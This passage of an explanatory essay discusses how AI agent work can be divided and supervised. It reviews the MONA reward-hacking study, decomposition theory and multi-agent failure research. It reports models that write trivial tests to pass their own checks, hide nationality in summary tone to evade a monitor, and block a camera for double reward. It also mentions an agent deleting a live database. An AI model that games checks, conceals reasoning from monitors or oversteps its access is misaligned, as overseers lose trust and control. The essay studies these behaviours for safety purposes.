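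The objection is more serious when more hidden thinking goes into each step. Byrnes was not worried about models that think very little between printed steps, but he doubted that they could do much useful work. He also assumed that future AI would learn largely by trial and error, somewhat as a human brain does, and warned that his argument might not apply to language models. Current agents are language models, but developers also train them heavily with reinforcement learning, so at least part of his argument probably applies to them.

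Ivan Vendrov doubted that a process is easier to understand than an outcome. He could probably predict the behaviour and failures of a machine-learning system better than those of an equally good program with thousands of lines of hand-written code, if he knew what outcome the system was trained to achieve and in what environment. Both could fail badly on inputs chosen to break them, but he thought such inputs were easier to generate automatically for the trained system, and so easier to guard against. He concluded that people might do better to spend their limited time specifying the outcome.

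This is a reasonable worry about large decompositions. An IT worker can reason about the clinic's four subtasks, but a project with 4,000 subtasks might be harder to understand than one clear goal. But people can predict an agent's behavior well from its goal only if the goal has no loopholes, or if somebody has thought of them. Rewarding the clinic's agent for a month without complaints left a loophole. Specifying outcomes better also does not reduce the shortage of outcome data for long-range work.

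### MONA

In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned the idea into a specific training method and tested it. They designed the method, whose name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", to prevent some kinds of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high reward through behaviour that its designers would not want.

They distinguish between hacks that take one step and hacks that take several. A chatbot that flatters a user to get a good rating needs only one step. A multi-step hack needs at least two, and no single step is enough alone. Suppose the clinic's agent first writes a set of checks for the converted dates and then converts them, earning a reward for each check that the conversion passes. It could write checks that use only dates like 25/04/2027, which can be read only one way. Every check would be correct, and a reviewer might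 well approve them. The conversion would then pass them all, even if it turned 3 April into 4 March.

Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this, because the reward for passing the checks also counts in favour of having written them. At step $i$, in situation $s_i$, it trains the model to choose the action $a_i$ that makes the following sum as large as possible:

$$r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\right]$$

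Here $r$ is the reward for a step, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that can make distant rewards count for less. The part in square brackets is everything the model earns later, and $\mathbb{E}$ means its expected value. MONA removes that part and puts an overseer's forecast in its place:

$$r^{I}(s_i,a_i)+r^{A}(s_i,a_i)$$

The first term, $r^{I}$, is the immediate reward for the step. The second, $r^{A}$, is the *approval*, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The training is myopic, or short-sighted, because it never credits a step with rewards that come later. But a good overseer thinks ahead when giving approval, so the model can still learn a long plan if the overseer can see why each step is a good idea.

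In the clinic example, an IT worker would score the checks by how useful they seem before anyone has run them, and passing them later wouldn't raise that score. The IT worker might not notice that the checks are too easy, but the agent would no longer gain anything by making them easy. MONA's main attraction is that it can prevent a hack that the overseer can't detect.

The agent still gains by impressing the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues use a formal model of incentives to prove that MONA removes the incentive to influence later situations and rewards but leaves the incentive to influence the current reward and approval. If easy checks looked better to the IT worker, the agent would learn to write them.

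### Three tests of MONA

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three artificial environments. Both methods got the same feedback on each step and differed only in whether later rewards counted.

The first environment resembles the clinic's checks. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote test cases for a programming problem and then code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write very simple tests and code that passed them without solving the problem. It earned high rewards, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, it earned lower rewards and wrote better code. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, which makes the setting less natural.

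In the second environment, the model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and those of an otherwise identical English applicant with more suspicion, and the monitor almost never penalised this. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, this model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model was unaffected and scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

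In one run, the researchers mistakenly rewarded the model for mentioning nationality instead of penalising it. The model still hid the information in its tone. *MONA three month later* suggests that earlier safety training had made the model less likely to mention nationality openly, so it learned to hide the information first. A model can therefore learn to conceal its reasoning without any pressure from a monitor.

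The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. The game ends when a camera detects a box going in. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole for a double reward. With MONA, it pushed in one box and stopped. MONA also removed the blocking behavior from an agent that had already learned it.

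These results depend on the overseer approving steps without looking at what happens next. In another version of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model finished each application, and approval was based on how well the copy's decision turned out. The model soon began hiding nationality in its summaries again, this time for the frozen copy to read. Asking a better forecaster can cause a similar problem. Traders in a prediction market, for example, might notice the hidden signal and predict a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would do well. The safest overseer approves only steps that they would know how to follow up themselves, but this restricts the model most.

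### What MONA gives up

MONA does not prevent hacks that fit inside one step. In the programming environment, a model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise making each step small enough to judge accurately and too small for the model to do anything unacceptably dangerous. This can be difficult, since the PocketOS agent deleted a live database in a single action. MONA also does not stop a model from planning a hack for reasons it acquired elsewhere, which is much the same as Byrnes's worry about hidden thinking.

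A model trained with MONA also can't learn good strategies that its overseer doesn't recognize as good. The standard example is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first thought the move was a mistake, and an overseer scoring moves by how promising they looked would have discouraged it.

Byrnes expects the loss to be far greater than a few brilliant moves. He imagines a model that is designing an aeroplane and proposes to ask a supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel bolts. This may be the right question, but an auditor would need to know almost as much about the project as the model does to tell. Because the model cares only about the rating, the auditor would have to recognise this question as better than thousands of similar ones that lead nowhere. The model might also request a document to settle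 some uncertainty, and the auditor could not tell whether it was really uncertain. Byrnes suspects that an AI trained this way might be unable to achieve anything significant.

The experiments don't establish how much performance MONA would lose on work where the reward is sound. All three environments contained a loophole for ordinary training to exploit, so MONA did better on the intended task almost by design. The grid experiment gives some indication, because the researchers could choose how many steps back to credit rewards. Longer horizons tended to improve the agent's performance but also made camera-blocking more likely. When the overseer's forecasts were poor, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well.

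Because of this drawback, Farquhar and colleagues advised against training the AI systems of the time with MONA, except where even rare hidden failures would be intolerable. They recommended more monitoring instead, arguing that developers could still find and fix most reward hacking before it did serious harm. They saw MONA as preparation for systems whose strategies people can no longer follow.

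### Later work and current practice

A follow-up paper, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), examines whether a trained model could act as the overseer. Heath first confirmed the original contrast using DeepMind's released data. Ordinary training led to camera-blocking in 91.5% of runs, while MONA with a perfect overseer led to none and produced the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour from examples. With the best learned overseer, there was also no camera-blocking, but the agent showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time.

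This is weak evidence that learned overseers are safe. Heath's agents trained for at most about 3,000 steps, compared with roughly a million in the original work, and mostly failed to learn the task. An agent that can't reliably push one box into a hole is unlikely to discover a way to cheat that requires two boxes. Heath also sees the result as a sign of too little training, and leaves open whether a learned overseer could support good performance without bringing the hacking back.

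*MONA three month later* points out that ordinary chatbot training is already quite similar to this approach. People rate single replies, and the model learns to get higher ratings, but nothing later in the conversation affects the reward for an earlier reply. Training agents that take many actions is different, because developers often have a final result to reward, such as a program that passes its tests.

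Many researchers also study how to score individual steps for such agents, but the scores often come from outcomes. Human labels are expensive, as *MM-PRM* (2025) explains, so many researchers estimate a step's quality by letting a model continue from it many times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), it is rarely clear whether an agent's individual action was correct, so researchers have to estimate this from eventual results. *PRO-Step* (2026) notes that most work on step scores still concerns formal reasoning, where steps can be checked by logic.

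Farquhar and colleagues rule out this way of scoring steps because it makes the scores depend on later results. If the clinic's agent wrote easy checks, its continuations would nearly always pass them, so writing them would get an excellent score. Training that rewards every step can therefore still have the weakness of outcome supervision. Scoring models also make errors, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on their scores can learn to exploit these errors without reasoning any better. It calls scoring models unsafe as the main source of reward.

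*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey from April 2026, lists MONA among the possible remedies for deceptive agents, but that doesn't show that anyone uses it on a commercial model. It is also unclear how the leading companies combine step scores and final results in their current agents. If a company tells the clinic that its agent learned from step-by-step feedback, the clinic should ask whether the scores came from people judging the steps in advance or from how the work turned out.

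## Which tasks can be divided

The second premise is that large tasks can be divided into pieces that people can limit and check. This is plainly true of some tasks, since factories and software companies depend on dividing them. It is less clear what those tasks have in common, and whether the work people most want from AI is like them.

### What makes a good division

Herbert Simon (1962), in *The architecture of complexity*, called a system *nearly decomposable* if the interactions between its parts are much weaker than those within them, but not negligible. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Thick walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, after a few hours the cubicles in each room have evened out but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at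 nearly the same temperature.

Simon stated that each part of such a system behaves almost independently of the others over a short period, and depends on them only in aggregate over a long period. One thermometer per room is therefore enough to predict how the building's temperatures will change in the long run. In a project with this structure, each worker could work on one part for a while without hearing from the others, and would later need only a short summary from them.

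Another of Simon's examples shows how much work a good division can save. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. A thief trying combinations blindly would need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief needs about 500. The dials are separate in both cases, but the task is divisible only when the clicks let the thief confirm each setting before finding the others.

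Simon admitted that nearly decomposable systems are a tiny fraction of all conceivable systems, but he thought them common in nature because complex things form much faster from stable smaller parts, so the ones that exist tend to have such parts. Paul Cilliers, introducing a reprint of Simon's article, found this "a little optimistic", because links that cut across the parts can have effects that nobody can predict in general. Simon's explanation also applies best to things with a history. People built the clinic's software in parts, so a job like moving its records has some natural dividing points. A research question that nobody has worked on may have none that anyone can see.

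Near-decomposability describes a good division but isn't a method for finding one. For software, the computer scientist David Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, compared a conventional division of a system with an unconventional one. Chidera (2022), in a summary with the same title, quotes his resulting advice: designers should list the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and give each one to a single part that hides it from the others. Programmers call this *information hiding*. If a decision changes, only the part that hides it has to change. Parnas thought that starting from a flowchart, which divides the work by the order of its steps, was almost always a mistake.

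The clinic made this mistake. Its four subtasks are the four stages of the move, in order. In this drawing of what they need from one another, each arrow points to the subtask that needs something:

```
            file                file             database
  export ----------> convert ----------> import ----------> switch
    |                   ^                                     ^
    +--- date order ----+                                     |
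    |                                                         |
    +--- time of the export ----------------------------------+
```

The arrows along the top are hard to overlook, because the next worker can't start without the file or the database. The lower two are easy to miss, because the work looks finished even if a worker guessed the date order or overlooked the bookings made after the export. The date order can be stated in a few words, but thousands of appointments depend on it. The amount of information passed between tasks is therefore a poor guide to how strongly one depends on the other.

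Following Parnas, the clinic could give one worker everything that depends on how the old system stores appointments. That worker would export the records with the months written as words, so nobody else would need to know the original order of day and month. A second worker would be responsible for which database is official at any moment, and therefore for any late bookings. Each of the two hidden dependencies would then fall within a single subtask. But the first worker would now have access to the old database while converting dates, and the second would need access to both databases. The division that best protects the result can therefore give workers broader permissions than another division would.

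### Ten minutes per programmer

From September to November 2018, Ought tested how well people could divide problems as they went along. It recruited 103 volunteer programmers to work in relay on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing code. One problem is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first programmer saw only the problem. After ten minutes, that programmer passed the shared notes and program to someone who had seen none of the work. The relay ended when a programmer found the correct answer, which the website could confirm automatically.

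The players began 40 problems, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four. The organisers concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than people working alone on problems like these. They had not rigorously compared the two, and they thought players might improve with practice. Many of the attempts were short. The average was 72 minutes per problem, and the organisers thought one of their players would need 20 to 90 minutes alone. Only 25 of the 40 chains had more than five players.

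The longest chain failed after 41 players had spent nearly seven hours on a problem about numbers whose neighbouring digits differ by one. They made substantial progress, but one line of the program didn't record a number's first digit, and the bug was still there when the last player finished. The organisers thought the bug probably contributed to the failure, since the program had become too complex for anyone to find it in ten minutes. Nobody was assigned to check each contribution before the next player built on it, so the relay tested dividing work without review, which is only half of the safety strategy.

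Notes also caused trouble. One player recalled opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. Sometimes reading the problem and the notes took the full ten minutes. This player made the most progress when a predecessor had left a specific request, such as a fast way to test whether a number is prime. A programmer can write that in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. Ben Goldhaber, who led the project, similarly concluded from watching the players that the first step is to decide what each subtask should return to whoever requested it.

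The relay was also sequential, with each participant passing the work to the next. In 2019 Ought moved on to software that arranged subtasks in a tree, where each person saw only one question. The organisers said the relay would be less relevant if this kind of division turned out to be important.

### A million moves with no mistakes

Meyerson and colleagues used a model to solve a million-move Towers of Hanoi puzzle by having it vote on every move. Each call to the model received a written strategy for the whole puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The researchers repeated the call for each move until one answer was three votes ahead, then used its position in the call for the next move. They discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens.

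The model was GPT-4.1 mini, which was small and cheap even at the time. Voting ended almost immediately for most moves, but one move took 18 rounds for no obvious reason. Length was a useful warning sign, since answers under about 700 tokens were wrong roughly once in a thousand times and longer ones about one time in ten. Discarding bad answers helped mainly by removing some of the errors that two calls would otherwise have made on the same move.

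The researchers also worked out why the pieces should be so small. Suppose a task has $n$ steps and each call handles $b$ of them. If a call costs $c$ per step, errs on each step with probability $p$, and has to win by $k$ votes, the expected cost is roughly

$$\frac{c\,n\,k}{(1-p)^{b-1}(1-2p)}$$

When each call handles $b$ steps, a vote helps only if two calls agree on all of them, and each added step lowers the chance of a fully correct answer. With a 1% error rate and a 95% target for finishing a million steps without a mistake, giving each call 100 steps about doubles the cost, and giving each call 1,000 multiplies it by more than 10,000.

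*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, a theoretical paper from 2026, interprets the 41-player chain's result as due to the lack of a vote after each move. In the paper's model, errors stay rare even in very long chains if the workers' results are checked against one another as they go. The paper calls the resemblance between voting and these checks structural, because the model assumes that checks are always sound, while a vote is only probably right. The model also leaves out debates between AI systems, whose messages can be persuasive and wrong.

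The puzzle had a known division and one correct answer for every move, and it was a favourable case in other ways too. The researchers supplied the strategy. All the next worker needed to know about the past was the position of the disks, whereas the relay players inherited pages of notes and a program with a hidden bug. The researchers could also measure the error rate on a sample of moves before paying for the full run.

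Meyerson and his co-authors distinguish *execution* (following a plan) from *insight* (coming up with one) and say they tested only execution. They leave open whether some important problems cannot be divided into short tasks, or can be divided only in ways that are too hard to find. In a first attempt to automate the search, some agents proposed ways to split the multiplication of large numbers into two parts, and others voted on the proposals. The researchers called the results promising, but people have known how to divide this task for centuries.

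### Wentworth's objection

In *The Plan* (2023), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues that planners can't divide a problem wherever they like ("You Don't Get To Choose The Problem Factorization"). The problem determines which divisions are good, and somebody has to study it to find them.

He illustrates this with an imaginary office where one team gathers a large pile of rocks and another tests widgets. Their manager decides that the teams need to consult each other only about office space. A widget tester then proposes clearing all the rocks out of the building and installing a machine that will shake the whole place. The manager immediately approves both ideas because neither affects the budget for office space. Everyone has followed the interface, but it didn't cover the ways one team's work could disrupt the other's.

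In a 2022 essay, Wentworth applied the point to AI safety. He described the essay as an uncharitable rant that gave his intuitions and not his considered view. He accepted that people can divide some work very well, including production lines and most of what competitive markets supply, but he objected to relying on division as a general strategy. A project such as making advanced AI safe contains many subproblems, each with its own subproblems. If people can't divide one of them without missing something crucial, the whole strategy fails.

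If each of 200 subproblems independently has a 99% chance of dividing well, the chance that all of them do is only about 13%. But this is a problem only for a plan that has to divide everything. A clinic that can't find a safe way to split the change-over can give all of it to one experienced person, or to one agent under closer supervision. The clinic then loses some protection during the change-over but keeps it for the tasks it can divide. However, the piece that can't be divided may also be the one that matters most, as it probably would be in research.

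Wentworth's evidence came mostly from ordinary work. A business owner who wants a contract knows what the business needs, and the lawyer knows the law. He expected an owner who was also an expert in contracts to write a much better one than the two of them together, even though people have had centuries and plenty of financial reasons to find a good way to divide this work. An engineer who replied said that, similarly, ten people can design a more complex product than one can, but they have to keep explaining their work to each other until their understanding largely overlaps, because the best solution to a problem with a laser is sometimes to change the software. The engineer thought that replacing the ten people with 100 who each have a tenth of the time would wreck the project.

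Another reader objected that large companies obviously achieve things individuals can't. Wentworth agreed that 100 people can put in 100 times as many hours, but he was asking whether they can succeed without any one of them doing a large share of the thinking. The distinction is fair, but it narrows his objection, because few companies that deploy agents need to limit every worker to ten minutes of thought.

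If the problem determines which divisions are good, whoever divides it needs to know it well. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to get better answers by using more computation, finds that divisions made by people suit tasks with a familiar process, such as designing, writing, reviewing and testing software. A fixed plan gives steadier results but can't adapt to an unusual case. Models can adapt their plans to each question but may skip a necessary subtask or add an irrelevant one. In many systems, people write the outline and a model fills in the details.

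In some systems, such as *OneDayAgent*, each subtask has its own objective but must also serve the user's original request. This might have helped the widget tester, who would have known that the company also wanted a pile of rocks. However, a subtask that depends on the whole request is no longer self-contained, and a worker who sees the whole request has more information to leak or misuse.

### Whether copies would coordinate better

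Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, questioned whether failures in human offices are much evidence about AI. Wentworth was mainly criticising HCH, an imaginary tree of people consulting copies of themselves. Dai pointed out that copies of one person would share the same interests, unlike the people in a real institution. The tree also has unlimited free labour, whereas institutions have to economise on people because they are expensive.

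Dai's argument drew on standard economic theories, which assume that participants want different things and use this to explain why firms exist and why markets waste resources. If participants want the same things, most of the waste in those models disappears. People in real organisations also have a reason to exaggerate their contributions, which makes it harder to tell whose work helped. Dai asked how anyone could know from human experience that copies with the same aims would still struggle.

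Wentworth answered that shared aims don't supply missing information. Prices, for example, help reconcile selfish people, but they also show each person how much something costs somebody else, which is useful even when everyone wants the same outcome. A participant in the discussion gave an example from a shared house early in the Covid pandemic. The housemates trusted one another but spent hours each week negotiating what each of them could do. They replaced their rules with a charge of one dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection a person took, and most of the negotiating stopped.

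Wentworth also cited start-ups of about 20 people where he had worked, which had plenty of trouble coordinating even though almost everyone was trying to help. He added a danger specific to a tree of copies. One copy near the bottom might ignore its question and report that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is persuasive, the copies above will pass it on, whether or not it is true. In a very large tree, the messages that reach the top may be the most persuasive rather than the most accurate.

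Dai agreed that working out another person's costs takes effort, but doubted that this matters much when labour is free. He was not very confident about this, and was sceptical of HCH for other reasons. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, suggested that AI models have a more practical advantage. A developer can teach a careful working routine to one model and then copy the model, while 1,000 employees would each have to be trained. Wentworth accepted this, but thought that proposals should then make such routines central and test them on people first.

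The clinic's date problem supports Wentworth's point about information. A thousand agents with identical aims still wouldn't know whether the day or the month comes first if the file doesn't show it. But Dai and Shah are right that copies can adopt habits that people would find tedious. Every agent could list its assumptions before starting, and a second agent could look for any that nobody had confirmed. This would catch the date problem if the first agent noticed that it was assuming an order, but would help less with assumptions that all the copies share without noticing.

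### Dividing until each piece can be checked

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a more recent paper from Google DeepMind, proposes dividing tasks to fit the available checks, which it calls "contract-first decomposition". A person or agent may delegate a subtask only if somebody can verify the outcome precisely. If the outcome is too subjective, expensive or complex to verify, the delegator keeps dividing the subtask until every piece matches an available check, such as an automated test or a formal proof.

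The delegator would draft several ways to divide the task and ask possible workers to estimate the cost, time and chance of success. It would keep the rejected drafts in case circumstances changed. The final specification for each piece would set the worker's role, resource limits and how often to report progress. Some pieces would go to people, because AI agents are unreliable at them or the field requires human judgement.

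For the clinic, the rule would work well on the export, where an IT worker can count the records. It would also have exposed the date problem early, because nobody can write a precise check for the converted dates without knowing the order of day and month. Writing the check first therefore reveals some dependencies that a planner would otherwise miss.

Smaller pieces are not always easier to verify, though the rule depends on this. Dividing a logo design into shape, colour and typeface doesn't produce parts that a test can check. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that such tasks usually need a person to say what they want and give feedback on several attempts. The clinic could check dozens of facts about the costs of merging with a neighbour and still have to judge whether to merge. The rule is more useful for identifying pieces the clinic shouldn't hand over than for finding better ways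 to divide the work.

### Signs that a task will divide well

Tomašev and his co-authors list features of tasks that affect how safely anyone can delegate them. Several also affect whether a task can be divided at all. A task that needs little background is easier to hand to a new worker, and one with an objective standard of success is easier to check in pieces. High uncertainty makes a fixed division risky, because workers may learn something halfway through that shows the pieces were wrong. The cases from Simon to the relay suggest three questions to ask before starting: whether anyone already knows a good division, how much a new worker has to learn, and whether a check can approve one piece without the others. Four jobs at the clinic differ widely on all three.

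| Job | Known division | What a new worker has to learn | Check on one piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate 200 patient leaflets | One leaflet at a time | A list of agreed medical terms | A bilingual nurse compares it with the original |
| Convert the appointment dates | One record at a time | The order of day and month | Staff compare it with the patient's letter |
| Find out why bookings sometimes vanish | None, since the cause could be anywhere | How the desk, the database and the staff work together | None until someone finds the cause |
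| Write a ten-year plan | A rough outline of topics | The clinic's money, staff and aims | Mostly opinion |

A job can also move up this table. If the clinic's staff find a way to make a booking vanish on demand, they can switch off one part of the system at a time and check whether the booking still vanishes. Each check is something like the click in Simon's safe, and an agent could run each one as a short, separate subtask on a copy of the system.

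## Dependencies that are lost when a task is divided

Suppose the clinic is in Britain, and its old system lists an appointment on 3 April at 9:00. The worker who converts the dates writes 9:00 in the file, meaning local time. The worker who imports the file assumes the times are in universal time (UTC), which is an hour behind British clocks on that date. The new database therefore stores the appointment as 9:00 UTC, and the booking desk sees it at 10:00.

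Both pieces pass review. One reviewer compares the converted file with the patient's letter, the other compares the database with the file, and each finds 9:00 in both places. A trial run on January's appointments would not reveal the error, because British time and universal time are the same in winter. From late March, when the clocks go forward, patients arrive an hour before the desk staff expect them.

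The clinic lost the convention for which clock the times refer to. When a task is divided, two workers may also make the same design decision differently, or workers may not know about a limit on the whole project, news that arrives after the plan is fixed, or the purpose of the work. A remedy for one of these problems often does little for another.

### Mars Climate Orbiter

A convention can get lost even after someone has written it down. NASA launched the Mars Climate Orbiter in December 1998. Lockheed Martin Astronautics operated the spacecraft, and navigators at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory worked out its course. The spacecraft occasionally fired small thrusters to remove momentum that had built up in its flywheels. Each firing also pushed it slightly off course, so ground software calculated the size of the push and put it in a file for the navigators.

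According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the file gave the pushes in pound-seconds, but the navigators' software read them as newton-seconds. A pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so the navigators underestimated every push by that factor, and the errors added up over nine months. They had aimed for the spacecraft to pass 226 km above Mars at its closest point, but it probably came within 57 km, too low to survive. NASA lost it on 23 September 1999.

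The project's written interface specification required newton-seconds. The ground software didn't follow it, and the investigators found no sign that anyone had tested that software from end to end.

Formatting errors made the file unusable for the first four months, but within about a week of receiving a corrected version in April 1999, the navigators could see that something was wrong with its numbers. They could not directly measure most of each push, because it was at right angles to the line between the spacecraft and Earth. The spacecraft itself calculated the pushes in the correct units and sent the results to Earth, but the navigators did not know this until long after launch. They had joined the project shortly before launch, after the design reviews and software tests, and they raised their concerns by email instead of through the formal process for reporting problems.

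Many opportunities to catch the error were therefore missed. A NASA (2009) safety message quoted Tom Gavin of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, who blamed "the failure of us to look at it end-to-end and find it".

### A decision that two workers make differently

Workers can also make choices that are reasonable separately but don't fit together. Suppose one agent writes the clinic's new registration form, which leaves the phone number blank until somebody asks the patient for it. Another writes the reminder system, which treats a blank number as a request not to be called. Patients who haven't been asked for their number will never get a reminder.

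*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of coding agents on 652 tasks in which each agent had to add a different feature to the same program. The researchers first wrote joint solutions to make sure that the features were compatible. Each agent worked on its own copy of the program and saw only its own assignment, but could send messages to its partner. The researchers then merged the two copies and ran tests for both features. Pairs using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that added both features.

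Messages between the agents reduced merge conflicts, which occur when both agents edit the same lines, but didn't raise the success rate. Pairs using GPT-5 succeeded on about 28% of tasks with or without messages. In one failure, the agents agreed on exactly which lines each would edit but never discussed what values their code should use. The two copies merged without conflict, but the program failed its tests.

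The researchers read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42%, an agent had heard its partner's plan but worked as if the partner were doing something else. In 32%, an agent broke a promise or made one that its partner couldn't check. Only 26% were mainly failures to communicate, so sending more messages would probably not have prevented most of the failures.

For these experiments, the researchers deliberately chose features that affected overlapping code, and a sensible planner would often give such features to one worker. The instructions also told the agents to prevent merge conflicts by agreeing on line numbers, so it is not surprising that they coordinated on line numbers more than on design. However, the researchers had tried to improve the instructions, which helped only slightly.

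### A limit on the whole project

Some requirements apply only to the total. If the clinic group has $400 for computing and allows each of ten agents to spend $50, every agent can stay within its limit while the group overspends by $100. Security can fail the same way if one worker publishes appointment times with patients' postcodes and another publishes the same appointment times with patients' ages. Each file may look anonymous, but anyone who combines them may be able to identify people.

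*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a catalogue of 63 incidents with deployed agents, including runaway loops, unlimited retries and exhausted budgets. Dividing tasks did not necessarily cause these incidents, since a single agent can also get stuck in a loop. But they show how total resource use can get out of control when each additional attempt seems acceptable on its own.

The orbiter had a similar problem with its safety margin. The navigators' estimates of its closest approach fell from 226 km to between 150 and 170 km, and then to 110 km in the last hour. The spacecraft could survive at any altitude above 80 km, so every estimate looked acceptable. The operations team discussed a final correction but had not prepared for one and did not make it. NASA found that the margin had shrunk throughout the flight without anyone analysing it properly.

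### News that arrives after the plan is fixed

The orbiter's solar panel was on one side, so sunlight gradually turned the spacecraft and built up momentum in its flywheels. The original plan was to flip the spacecraft 180 degrees every day to cancel this effect. Engineers later dropped the flip as unnecessary, but nobody told the navigators. The thrusters then fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected, and each firing added another wrong number to their calculations. Dropping the flip might have been harmless if the units had been right.

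AI agents also struggle to share new information with each other. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, lets one agent divide a large job among several others. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) reports that each agent assumes the others know what it knows, and that agents don't pass messages around the team unless developers specifically work on this, because their training never required it. Yan lists as an open problem how an agent can report a discovery that should change what the others are doing. The clinic would have this problem if the worker exporting the records found that one doctor kept appointments in a separate spreadsheet.

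### The purpose of the work

A worker told to remove duplicate appointments might find two bookings at the same time for patients with the same surname, address and date of birth, and delete one. If the patients are twins, one of them loses an appointment. The deletion fits the instruction but defeats its purpose, which was to give each patient the right booking.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a possible example of a lost dependency, from an experiment on combining human and AI judgement. GPT-5-mini divided hard questions into subtasks and answered them, people answered the ones it was unsure about, and the model combined the results. Compared with people working unaided, this raised accuracy by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 10 on questions that required factual research. It made no difference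 on three sets of questions about detecting deception. The researchers think the model's subtasks covered what each conversation was about but not whether anyone in it was being deceptive. They did not test this explanation, and the experiment used only about ten questions from each deception set.

Splitting a task into smaller pieces can make lost dependencies harder to notice. Monospace Mentor's *AI can be a great help in doing the wrong thing well* (2026) describes a developer who told an agent to retry a failed job in smaller chunks and got well-tested code that was far too elaborate for a simple website.

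### How often teams of agents fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures in runs from seven systems in which several agents work together. Six experts developed a list of 14 types of failure from reading transcripts. They agreed closely, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model then used the list to label 1,642 runs.

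About 44% of the failures in the study were system design problems, such as agents ignoring their instructions or not knowing when to stop. Another 32% were misalignment between agents, such as ignoring another agent's input or failing to ask for clarification. In one run, an agent knew what format a login required for the username but did not tell its supervisor. The supervisor did not ask, and the login kept failing. The remaining 24% of failures were missing or faulty checks. These shares are approximate, since an earlier version of the study reported 42%, 37% and 21%.

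The study doesn't show how many failures result from dividing the task. A single agent can also ignore its instructions, so much of the largest category might have occurred without a team. The second category most closely matches lost dependencies.

The models were also from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3.7. Later researchers have used the same categories, but not always with stronger models. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) applied them to teams running on two fairly small open models. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) is more relevant to bounded subtasks because it covers agents that each keep their own private information. This isolation removes some of the original failures, such as losing the shared conversation history, because the teams have no shared history. But agents still fail to use work they have delegated, and distortion of a task's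 scope gets worse.

In a more controlled comparison, Kim, Gu and colleagues (*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, 2025) tested a single agent and four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. All five designs had the same tools and the same total computation. The finance and planning columns show each team's success rate relative to the single agent's.

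| Design | How it works | Finance | Planning | Average success, all six sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | – | – | 47% |
| Independent | Agents work separately, and nobody compares their results before joining them | +57% | −70% | 37% |
| Centralised | A coordinator assigns the work and checks it | +81% | −50% | 46% |
| Decentralised | Agents discuss the work with one another | +75% | −42% | 48% |
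| Hybrid | A coordinator, plus some direct discussion | +73% | −39% | 45% |

The finance tasks suited teams because agents could study a company's filings, its operations and regulatory news at the same time. The planning tasks took place in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. A single agent built a wall by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting it. A team split the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among three agents, although only the crafting agent was needed. Some of the loss came from coordination, because messages used computation that a single agent could spend on the task.

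The study reports that errors grew 17.2-fold in independent teams but only 4.4-fold in teams with a coordinator. These figures estimate, based on the transcripts, how much extra work coordination failures caused. The number of failed tasks grew by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. On average, independent teams failed 63% of tasks, centralised teams 54% and single agents 53%, so a coordinator does seem to help, but far less than one would conclude from the first two figures.

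The coordinator helped most clearly with keeping track of facts. The rate at which agents overlooked something established earlier was 8% with a coordinator and 24% in independent teams. The rate was between 16% and 25% for single agents, so giving one agent all the information doesn't guarantee that it will use it.

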